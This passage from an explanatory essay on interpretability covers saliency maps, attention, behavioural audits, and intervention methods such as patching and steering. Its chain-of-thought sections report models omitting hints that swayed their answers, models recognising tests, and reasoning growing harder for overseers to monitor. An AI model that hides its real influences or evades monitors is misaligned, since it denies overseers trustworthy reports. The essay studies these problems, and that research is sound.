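Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and admit that preferring one of the last two answers "seems somewhat subjective". They offer a mathematical argument for their method. Every path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, but only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. This argument rules out some arbitrary choices but doesn't determine which baseline to use.

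### Grad-CAM

The methods so far work on individual pixels, and their maps can look like scattered dots. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works on a later stage of the network. It applies to *convolutional* networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a *feature map*, a grid of activations that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. In the last convolutional layer, detectors tend to respond to recognisable things, such as parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their rough position.

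Grad-CAM combines these feature maps in two steps:

αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the score for the chosen class, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and αₖ estimates how much activity in that map raises the score. The method multiplies each feature map by its αₖ, adds the results, and discards negative totals so that only evidence for the class remains. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which they enlarged to cover the image.

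A faithfulness check compared the maps with occlusion on 2,510 images. The correlation between the two rankings of image regions was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for an older gradient method.

Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how easily someone could misread such a map. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network identified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer", the dog's breed, and "tiger cat" still picked out the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness, and it is useful to know that the network still contained evidence for the dog. But an accurate map of the dog doesn't explain why the network answered "airliner".

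### Finding the input that excites a unit

A saliency map concerns one input. *Feature visualisation* instead looks for what a unit responds to in general. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the unit's activation, while the weights stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes, by searching for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

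The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replacing S with the activation of a hidden unit gives a picture of that unit.

The search result depends on the investigator's choice of penalty as well as on the unit. In the loan scorer, h2 equals the debt, so without a penalty, a search for the input that most activates it would increase the debt forever. With the penalty, the search maximises x2 − λx2² and stops at x2 = 1/(2λ), which is a debt of 2 if λ is 0.25 and a debt of 1 if λ is 0.5.

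Real networks have a worse version of this problem. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that an unconstrained search produces noise and meaningless fine patterns that strongly activate the unit but do not occur in real life. Researchers therefore blur the image during the search, shift it around, or use a second model to keep it looking natural. The second model gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear which details came from the network under study.

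Used carefully, pictures of activations can correct a mistaken guess about what a unit detects. One unit's picture in *Feature Visualization* contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A search for several different images that activated the same unit produced some without eyes, so fur seemed a better guess. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single description fits it.

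Even a perfect picture of every hidden unit would not be enough to determine the decision. In the loan scorer, the search would correctly find that h1 responds to low income and h2 to debt. It would find the same under the reversed weights, where the approved applicant is refused even though the activations are still 0 and 0.6.

Zeiler and Fergus found a similar gap in a real network. For a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct answer the most. In another photograph, the most active feature map responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog. A strong activation shows that the network has detected something, but later layers may make little use of it.

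### The dispute over attention

Networks that process text often include a mechanism that looks like a ready-made explanation. *Attention* assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, the network turns each token t into a list of numbers hₜ, called its hidden state, and then bases its prediction on the weighted average

h = Σₜ αₜhₜ

A heatmap can colour each word by its attention weight αₜ, which makes it tempting to read the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. Although the α's are usually called weights, they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each text.

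Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation on tasks such as judging film reviews. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information about the whole text. They reasoned that if attention explained predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction.

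Jain and Wallace found that a network's attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. On film reviews from the website IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. For messages about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1. When they shuffled the attention weights at random, the output often hardly changed. In one negative review, the network attended most to the word "waste", but a different set of weights concentrated on "was" gave the same output, 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive.

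If a recurrent network has spread the same information to every position, all the hidden states equal some common value c. Then Σαₜhₜ = c whatever the attention weights are, because they add up to 1. Real hidden states are not identical, but the more they overlap, the less the weights affect the sum. Jain and Wallace's results are consistent with this. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

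Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had detached those parts and picked new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual network would attend to "was". Finding another explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

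"Attention is not not Explanation" also showed that some of the tasks were poor tests of attention as an explanation. On two sets of news and discussion texts, making all attention weights equal barely reduced performance, so attention could hardly have explained much. On the other tasks, the paper transferred attention weights from the trained network to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. For recognising diabetes from hospital notes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the transferred ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The trained weights had evidently captured which words were informative.

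Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, although the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On IMDb reviews, one such network performed as well as the original with substantially different attention. When they transferred this kind of attention to the simple model, the model usually did badly, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes task. The exception was a task on types of anaemia, where the model did as well as it had with the original attention.

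Much of the dispute was therefore about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can offer a plausible account of which words are informative, but they agree that their own results "should provide pause" to anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. That concession is what matters to somebody contesting a refused loan. Akula and Zhu (2022) later ran experiments with people and reached a negative conclusion in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, even for tasks where attention does track importance.

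These experiments all used recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Current language models stack many attention layers, each of which mixes information between tokens. The 2019 figures do not transfer directly to these models, but the same caution applies, because an attention weight on a token's position in a late layer may reflect information that came from elsewhere in the text.

### What the pictures have helped people find

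The best argument for heatmaps is that people have used them to find faults in models, then confirmed those faults in other ways. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most famous example. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The study examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs.

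Heatmaps for many of the horse pictures highlighted a corner containing a small tag that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images carried this tag. The heatmaps could only suggest that the classifier relied on it, so the researchers edited the images to check. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Anyone with black-box access could have run those tests, but only after finding a reason to suspect the tag. Ordinary accuracy figures didn't reveal the problem, because the test images came from the same collection and carried the same tags.

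Thousands of heatmaps are too many to inspect one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program group similar ones and then inspected the groups. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates their analysis of the horse classifier with publicly available tools and includes a guide for repeating it. This makes the method easier to check and reuse. The recreation is weaker evidence that the tools would catch an unknown fault, because the fault in the horse pictures was already known.

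Medical models also use shortcuts. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such shortcuts, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among them. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The training images of infected and uninfected patients had often come from different sources, so the networks could predict the disease from any feature that distinguished the sources.

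Heatmaps pointed to areas outside the lungs, including the text markers that hospitals put on X-rays. The networks also performed much worse on images from other hospitals, which confirmed that something was wrong. The heatmaps helped identify the shortcut, which the drop in performance could not do, but they could not show how much harm it did. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at new hospitals is not enough by itself, since a shortcut may work there too.

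In other cases, retraining helped confirm what the maps suggested. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned to use gender. The researchers then counted the pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly, compared with 82% before. The maps led the researchers to suspect gender bias, and the count and retraining made the suspicion convincing. However, swapping photographs changes more than gender, so this evidence is less precise than removing one tag from one image.

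Pictures have also helped engineers find faults in a network's design. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to examine the network's architecture, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of the early layers of a leading image classifier to find gaps and distortions in what it detected. They made its first detectors smaller and more closely spaced, and the new version classified images more accurately.

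### When the picture points the wrong way

These successes all included a check, and an experiment with Grad-CAM shows what can happen without one. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) built an image classifier that cannot use the bottom 24% of an image, because they permanently set the relevant weights to zero. The classifier was still reasonably accurate, choosing the correct class out of 1,000 for 66.5% of test images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the block.

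The researchers then gave the model images with one object in the visible part and another in the blocked strip. Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip. On a scale from 0 (no highlighting in the strip) to 100 (all of it in the strip), Grad-CAM averaged about 22, and six related methods scored between 18 and 56. Nobody could have spotted the error by looking at the maps, because viewers expect to see an object highlighted.

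Grad-CAM's averaging step causes the fault. Suppose a feature map has just two cells, with activation 3 at the top and 5 at the bottom, and the network computes its score as twice the top cell. The gradients are 2 and 0, so their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this average and gets 3 and 5, so its map is brightest in the cell that has no effect on the score. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead, which gives 6 and 0. In the experiment, HiResCAM correctly scored exactly 0.

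Advocates can fairly reply that researchers found this fault, explained it and had a remedy. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM had passed an earlier, widely used test, which checks whether a map changes when researchers randomise the network's weights. Passing one such test therefore does not make a method reliable in general.

### Which question does a map answer?

Defenders of heatmaps now tend to claim less than the early papers did. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method rests on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, the path from it, or the way of removing a feature. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Mathematical results imply that some disagreement is unavoidable.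 They also distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which an intervention would reveal. On this view, a heatmap is a source of hypotheses about the model, and researchers who publish one should report the choices behind it, for which the survey provides a ten-item checklist.

The loan scorer shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. With a baseline of no income and no debt, the approved applicant's income has an attribution of +1. If the baseline is instead an applicant with income 1 and no debt, whose score is 1, the attribution of income is 0 and that of debt is still −0.3. Both calculations are correct because they compare the approved applicant with different baselines. If a heatmap is published without its baseline, readers have to guess which comparison it shows.

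Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, extend this point to the questions people ask about images. Someone may want to know why a network answered "husky", why it answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it identified a dog at all. They therefore sort explanations by whether they involve a comparison and by how broad the category is. They argue that a map is easy to misread if it isn't labelled with the question it answers.

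Suppose a simplified network's husky score is 3 × muzzle + 2 × pale eyes, and its shih-tzu score is 3 × muzzle. The gradient of the husky score is 3 for the muzzle and 2 for the eyes, so an ordinary map is brightest on the muzzle. But the gradient of the husky score minus the shih-tzu score is 0 for the muzzle and 2 for the eyes, because the muzzle raises both scores equally and so doesn't help the network tell the two breeds apart.

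Stating the question also makes a map easier to test. If a map shows why a network preferred one class to another, blacking out its brightest regions should shift the network towards the other class. Elisha and colleagues score maps by blacking out the top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities. This has the same problem as other occlusion tests, because a partly blackened photograph is unlike anything in training. They repeated the tests with blurring and random noise in place of black, and report that the trends stayed the same.

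## The case for judging AI systems by their behaviour

Elisha and colleagues check a heatmap by altering the image and seeing whether the network's answer changes. Advocates of behavioural evidence would run the same kind of test without the heatmap. Wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant whatever happened inside the program, and outsiders can count wrong refusals without seeing the code or weights. People already trust one another on this basis. For example, a hospital hires a surgeon based on training and results, without examining the surgeon's brain.

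### How well people explain themselves

A surgeon can at least give reasons for a decision, but those reasons may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Their explanations were sincere but did not match what had influenced them.

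John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) applied this lesson to AI in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They argue that regulators who demand to see an algorithm's inner workings hold it to a standard that no judge or loan officer meets. Judges decide whether to believe a witness partly on impressions, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn those decisions. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. Yet society accepts a short statement of reasons from both.

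Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, and by the beliefs and goals that would make the behaviour sensible. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her goal explains the decision well enough, and a description of her neurons would only obscure it. An algorithm's operator can offer a similar explanation by disclosing how much each factor counted, or what change would have produced a different result. Zerilli and colleagues still want strict auditing of both people and machines where the stakes are high. They would accept a tougher standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

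Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, described research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans. The researchers think people mistakenly believe they understand how other humans make decisions. This may explain the double standard, but it doesn't show that the double standard is wrong.

### The comparison with medicine

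The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has good evidence that a treatment works but little idea why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories, meanwhile, have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

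London objects to choosing a simple model over a more accurate opaque one without evidence that patients gain something in return. He calls a blanket preference for simple models "simply a lethal prejudice". He proposes a process similar to drug approval. Regulators would allow a system only for specific tasks on which it had proved accurate in trials against current practice, and hospitals would keep auditing it as conditions changed.

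In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, over explanations of individual decisions. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network found a sign of pneumonia there or something irrelevant. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the network saw what a doctor would have seen.

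*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice on practical grounds. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and an accurate system won't save lives if doctors ignore it. How much accuracy is worth giving up for interpretability is an empirical question, and London's trials could help settle it if they measured what happens to patients when doctors use each system.

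### Is a double standard justified?

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend stricter demands on machines with the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability software, which pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software did this because it "believed" that the nose was too high. This explanation doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change software far more easily than a brain, and so bear more responsibility for how it works.

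Another argument for judging AI systems by their behaviour is that some networks combine inputs in ways that match no everyday concept. A description of such a network's "reasons" in ordinary language is therefore an approximation, and the person giving it may be unable to check whether it is faithful.

A behavioural test could also have exposed the Boeing fault, if someone had fed the software a false reading from that sensor. But engineers who know that a system depends on one sensor have an obvious reason to run that test. The example supports inspecting the design to choose tests, and engineers can still judge the system by the results.

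Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* raises an objection that is harder to accommodate. Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but argues that what matters is what the opaque part might do. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so long experience shows roughly what to expect from them. AI systems learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly. A prejudiced person discriminates in fairly predictable ways, while a model may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them. Hill would be equally wary of a new kind of human with an unfamiliar mind, so on this view there is no double standard.

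This objection weakens the analogy with the surgeon. A surgeon's record is reassuring partly because surgeons have so much else in common, including a wish to keep their patients alive. With a model, nearly all the reassurance has to come from its record, so the quality of the tests matters more.

### Testing from outside

The simplest method is the counterfactual test. Suppose an outsider can submit applications to the original loan scorer but sees only approvals and refusals. With debt fixed at 0.6, an income of 0 leads to refusal and an income of 2 to approval, so the decision changes somewhere in between. The outsider tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range where the decision changes, and repeats.

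| Income tried | Decision | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | refuse | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | refuse | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | approve | 0.75 and 0.875 |

Ten such trials narrow the range to a width of about 0.002 around an income of 0.8. Repeating the search with a debt of 0.2 gives an income of 0.6. If the boundary is a straight line, these two points determine the rule, which is that income must be at least 0.5 plus half the debt.

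The trials cannot determine the weights, because b = 1.5, v1 = −2 and v2 = −1 produce the same decisions as the original values. An applicant has little reason to care which set the lender uses. A more serious problem is that the outsider assumes the decision changes only once. If the program also refused everyone with an income between 1.30 and 1.31, this search would miss those refusals.

Social scientists developed a version of this test for human decision-makers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with names common among white Americans received callbacks about 10% of the time, compared with about 6.5% for names common among Black Americans. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications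 were unlikely to explain the gap. An auditor can test screening software the same way, by submitting each CV twice and changing only the name. The reporters who varied the details of invented welfare recipients in Rotterdam used much the same approach.

Some systems respond to a person's history, so auditors create test accounts. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used a program to simulate 1,000 web users. The program set half of them to male and half to female on Google's ad settings page, sent them all to job-hunting sites, and recorded the ads they then saw on a news site. Ads for a coaching service that promised highly paid executive jobs appeared 1,852 times for the men and 318 for the women. The experiment established that the gender setting made a difference, but could not establish whether Google, the advertiser or competition from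 other advertisers was responsible.

Auditors can also compare predictions with what happened later. If a lender's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default, and an auditor can check this separately for men and women or for different ethnic groups. But the lender learns only whether approved applicants repay. To find out whether the model refuses people who would have repaid, the lender would have to approve some applicants at random despite their scores.

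Accurate predictions can also lead to harmful decisions. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that, in hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without it. Hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A model that learned this pattern would predict deaths accurately under existing practice, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would endanger patients with asthma. London proposes approving a system only for the question on which testers have validated it. That would prevent the misuse if someone noticed that predicting who is likely to die is different from determining who needs treatment.

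### Racial bias in a health-risk score

The choice of outcome was also crucial in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program did not take race as an input. It gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% were automatically considered for the extra care.

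The researchers had records from a large hospital, so they could compare Black and white patients who received the same score. The Black patients were sicker. Among patients above the automatic threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The score predicted medical costs about equally well for both groups, which explained the result. The developer had trained the program to predict spending as a substitute for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to treatment, so predicting their costs correctly understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination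 of health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84%.

This is probably the best example of the value of behavioural evidence, because nobody needed to interpret any weights. Inspecting the network would have revealed little anyway, since the program was doing what its makers had trained it to do. But the researchers had far more than ordinary black-box access. They knew what the program was supposed to predict and had each patient's race, illnesses and costs. A patient who asked why the program had passed them over could have learned none of this by submitting queries. An auditor who checked the score only against costs would have found nothing wrong.

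### How much a clean record proves

Some failures are too rare for a few hundred comparisons to reveal. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from those it will meet in use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

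If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million decisions. The true rate may be far lower, but the testers can't establish that from these results. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, they would need three million tests without a failure.

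The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Rewording each of 100 cases in 100 ways produces 10,000 tests, but if the system treats all versions of a case alike, the bound is close to 3/100, or 3%.

The maximum failure rate estimated from testing no longer holds if real use differs from the tests. Suppose 1% of a lender's applicants are self-employed, the tests include none, and the model wrongly refuses one in ten of them. A million decisions would then include 1,000 wrongful refusals of self-employed people, more than three times the estimated maximum. Users may also search for inputs that cause failures, and some models recognise when they are being tested. An update can make old results irrelevant overnight, as happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025.

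### The reasoning a model writes out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is text that the model produces, so it is behavioural evidence rather than a direct view of the model's computation. The model uses this text in computing what comes next, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, which is an advantage over the shoppers' explanations. But the model may also use information that it never mentions.

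Researchers test for such omissions with hints:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours another answer.
3. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an influential hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, asking each one once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total.

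The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. How often models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with people. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw just the answer would usually not learn that a hint had influenced it.

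These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates can vary even more with the type of influence. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) disputes the test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so searching the text for an acknowledgement can mislead whether or not it finds one. This is a reasonable objection to calling every omission a lie, but it is less helpful to someone contesting a decision. Suppose a model reviews a loan file in which an employee has written "probably refuse".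 If its reasoning discusses only income and debt, the model may have used every step it gives, but the applicant will still not learn about the note that changed the decision.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

Developers also use the chain of thought for a more modest purpose, to catch misbehaviour. The text need not explain everything the model does, as long as it often contains signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. It also warned that this advantage might not last if training methods change or models continue to grow.

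In March 2026 the evidence was still encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. Such models will have trouble keeping incriminating thoughts out of it.

By the end of the year, both OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting a decline. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its chain of thought contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than that of earlier models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The Astra result is more direct evidence of lost information, because the Mythos result concerns an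 ability and does not show how often the model leaves out something important.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examined possible causes by measuring how well models could solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they could control one when they wrote it. Models got better at solving problems without a chain of thought as their *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to network design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability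 but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

Developers want to lower perplexity because a model that predicts text better is generally more useful. But *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that such a model can also do more work without writing anything down. The post adds that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the network do extra computation before it produces each token, and none of it appears in the text.

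Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, similarly reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought, C, for being informative about the model's output, Y. They use *mutual information*, which for a given question x is

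I(C; Y | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | C, x)

One training method gives a model a high reward when reading its reasoning makes its output much easier to predict. It does not train the model to satisfy a particular monitor, since that could teach the model to fool that monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

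But predicting an output is easier than finding its cause. In the hint tests, a chain of thought that argued for the suggested answer would make the output perfectly predictable even if it never mentioned the hint. Lindsey instead argues that the decline makes it more urgent to have methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

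## The case for tracing causes inside the network

Researchers who trace causes inside a network agree with Lindsey that activations are worth inspecting directly, but they also want to know whether the output depends on them. A picture of activations can show that a unit was active without showing whether it affected the output, as with Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car. So these researchers change an internal state and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

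Tracing causes inside a network is useful mainly because it can prove an explanation wrong. Anyone who says that a network refused a loan because of a particular unit is predicting that it would have decided differently without that unit. If they switch the unit off and the network still refuses, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

The approach requires white-box access. Anthropic ran most of the experiments below on its own Claude models, whose weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. But outsiders can still apply one of the main methods to models with public weights, using software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

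### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it by asking how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
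3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

If overwriting a component moves the answer towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Using an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs.

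The loan scorer is small enough to patch by hand. Under the original weights, an applicant with income 2 and debt 0.6 scores 0.7, and an applicant with no income and a debt of 1.6 scores −0.8. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) measures the effect of a patch as the share of the gap that it closes:

share restored = (patched − refused) / (approved − refused)

| Run | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision | Share restored |
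|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | approve | – |
| Refused applicant | 1 | 1.6 | −0.8 | refuse | – |
| Refused applicant, with h1 from the approved run | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | refuse | 67% |
| Refused applicant, with h2 from the approved run | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | refuse | 33% |

The income shortfall accounts for two thirds of the gap, but correcting it alone does not produce an approval. In the other direction, copying either of the refused applicant's activations into the approved run turns the approval into a refusal. Each unit's approved value was therefore necessary for approval, but neither was sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that researchers who patch in only one direction can miss part of a mechanism.

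Networks can also contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components that are normally idle but take over when researchers disable the main one. In one study the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the main component looked only about 30% as important as it was.

### Steering

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run:

h → h + αv

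Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. One way to get v is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another that differs in a single respect.

The applicant with no income and a debt of 0.6 has activations (1, 0.6) and a score of −0.3. Steering with v = (−1, 0) reduces the shortfall and changes the score to α − 0.3, so the refusal becomes an approval once α reaches 0.8. This agrees with the earlier counterfactual test, in which the same applicant needed an income of 0.8 to be approved.

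With α = 2, however, h1 becomes −1 and the score becomes 1.7. For real applicants, h1 is never negative and the score never exceeds 1. Suppose the program also contained a unit h3 = max(0, −h1) that raised the score. This unit would be 0 for every real applicant, but strong steering would activate it. A researcher would then see the expected approval and credit the wrong mechanism.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range. It also gives artificial examples in which a hidden pathway then produces the behaviour the researcher expected. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests methods for detecting such false confirmations on cases where the true mechanism is known.

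Careful experiments can reduce the worry that intervening on activations merely disrupts the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how the model Gemma 3 produces the confidence it states in its answers. Steering, patching and added noise pushed the activations about equally far from normal at one token and at the next, but only the changes at the first token markedly affected stated confidence. If the interventions had merely disrupted the model, the effects should have been similar at both tokens.

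### Sparse autoencoders

Steering needs a meaningful direction, and single units often don't provide one, as with the unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. In 2025 the usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name.

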